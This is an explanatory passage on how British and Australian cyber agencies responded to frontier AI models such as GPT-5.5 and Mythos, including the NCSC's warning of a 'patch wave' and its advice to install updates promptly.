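British advice changed little after GPT-5.5 appeared. In April, before the model's release, the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI-driven attacks. The letter recommended the same steps as for ordinary attacks, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. It advised boards to take security seriously and businesses to use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. It also pointed businesses to a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

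The NCSC published more urgent advice on 1 May, the day after the institute's report on GPT-5.5. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers many hidden flaws in a short time. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Whitehouse saw a growing risk of large-scale attacks when skilled people use AI tools. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" of weaknesses that software makers have left unrepaired for years. According to SQ Magazine, the recommended steps include turning on automatic updates and installing updates by default.

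The one-day gap doesn't show that GPT-5.5 prompted this advice. Whitehouse blamed AI-driven discovery of flaws in general, and Glasswing alone was already producing thousands of findings that would need patches. A later summary, the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, also attributes the threat to frontier AI in general.

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, named GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports the agency's warning that organisations could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind the best models. The agency also said that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries. Like the NCSC, it advised organisations to install patches promptly and expose fewer systems to attack.
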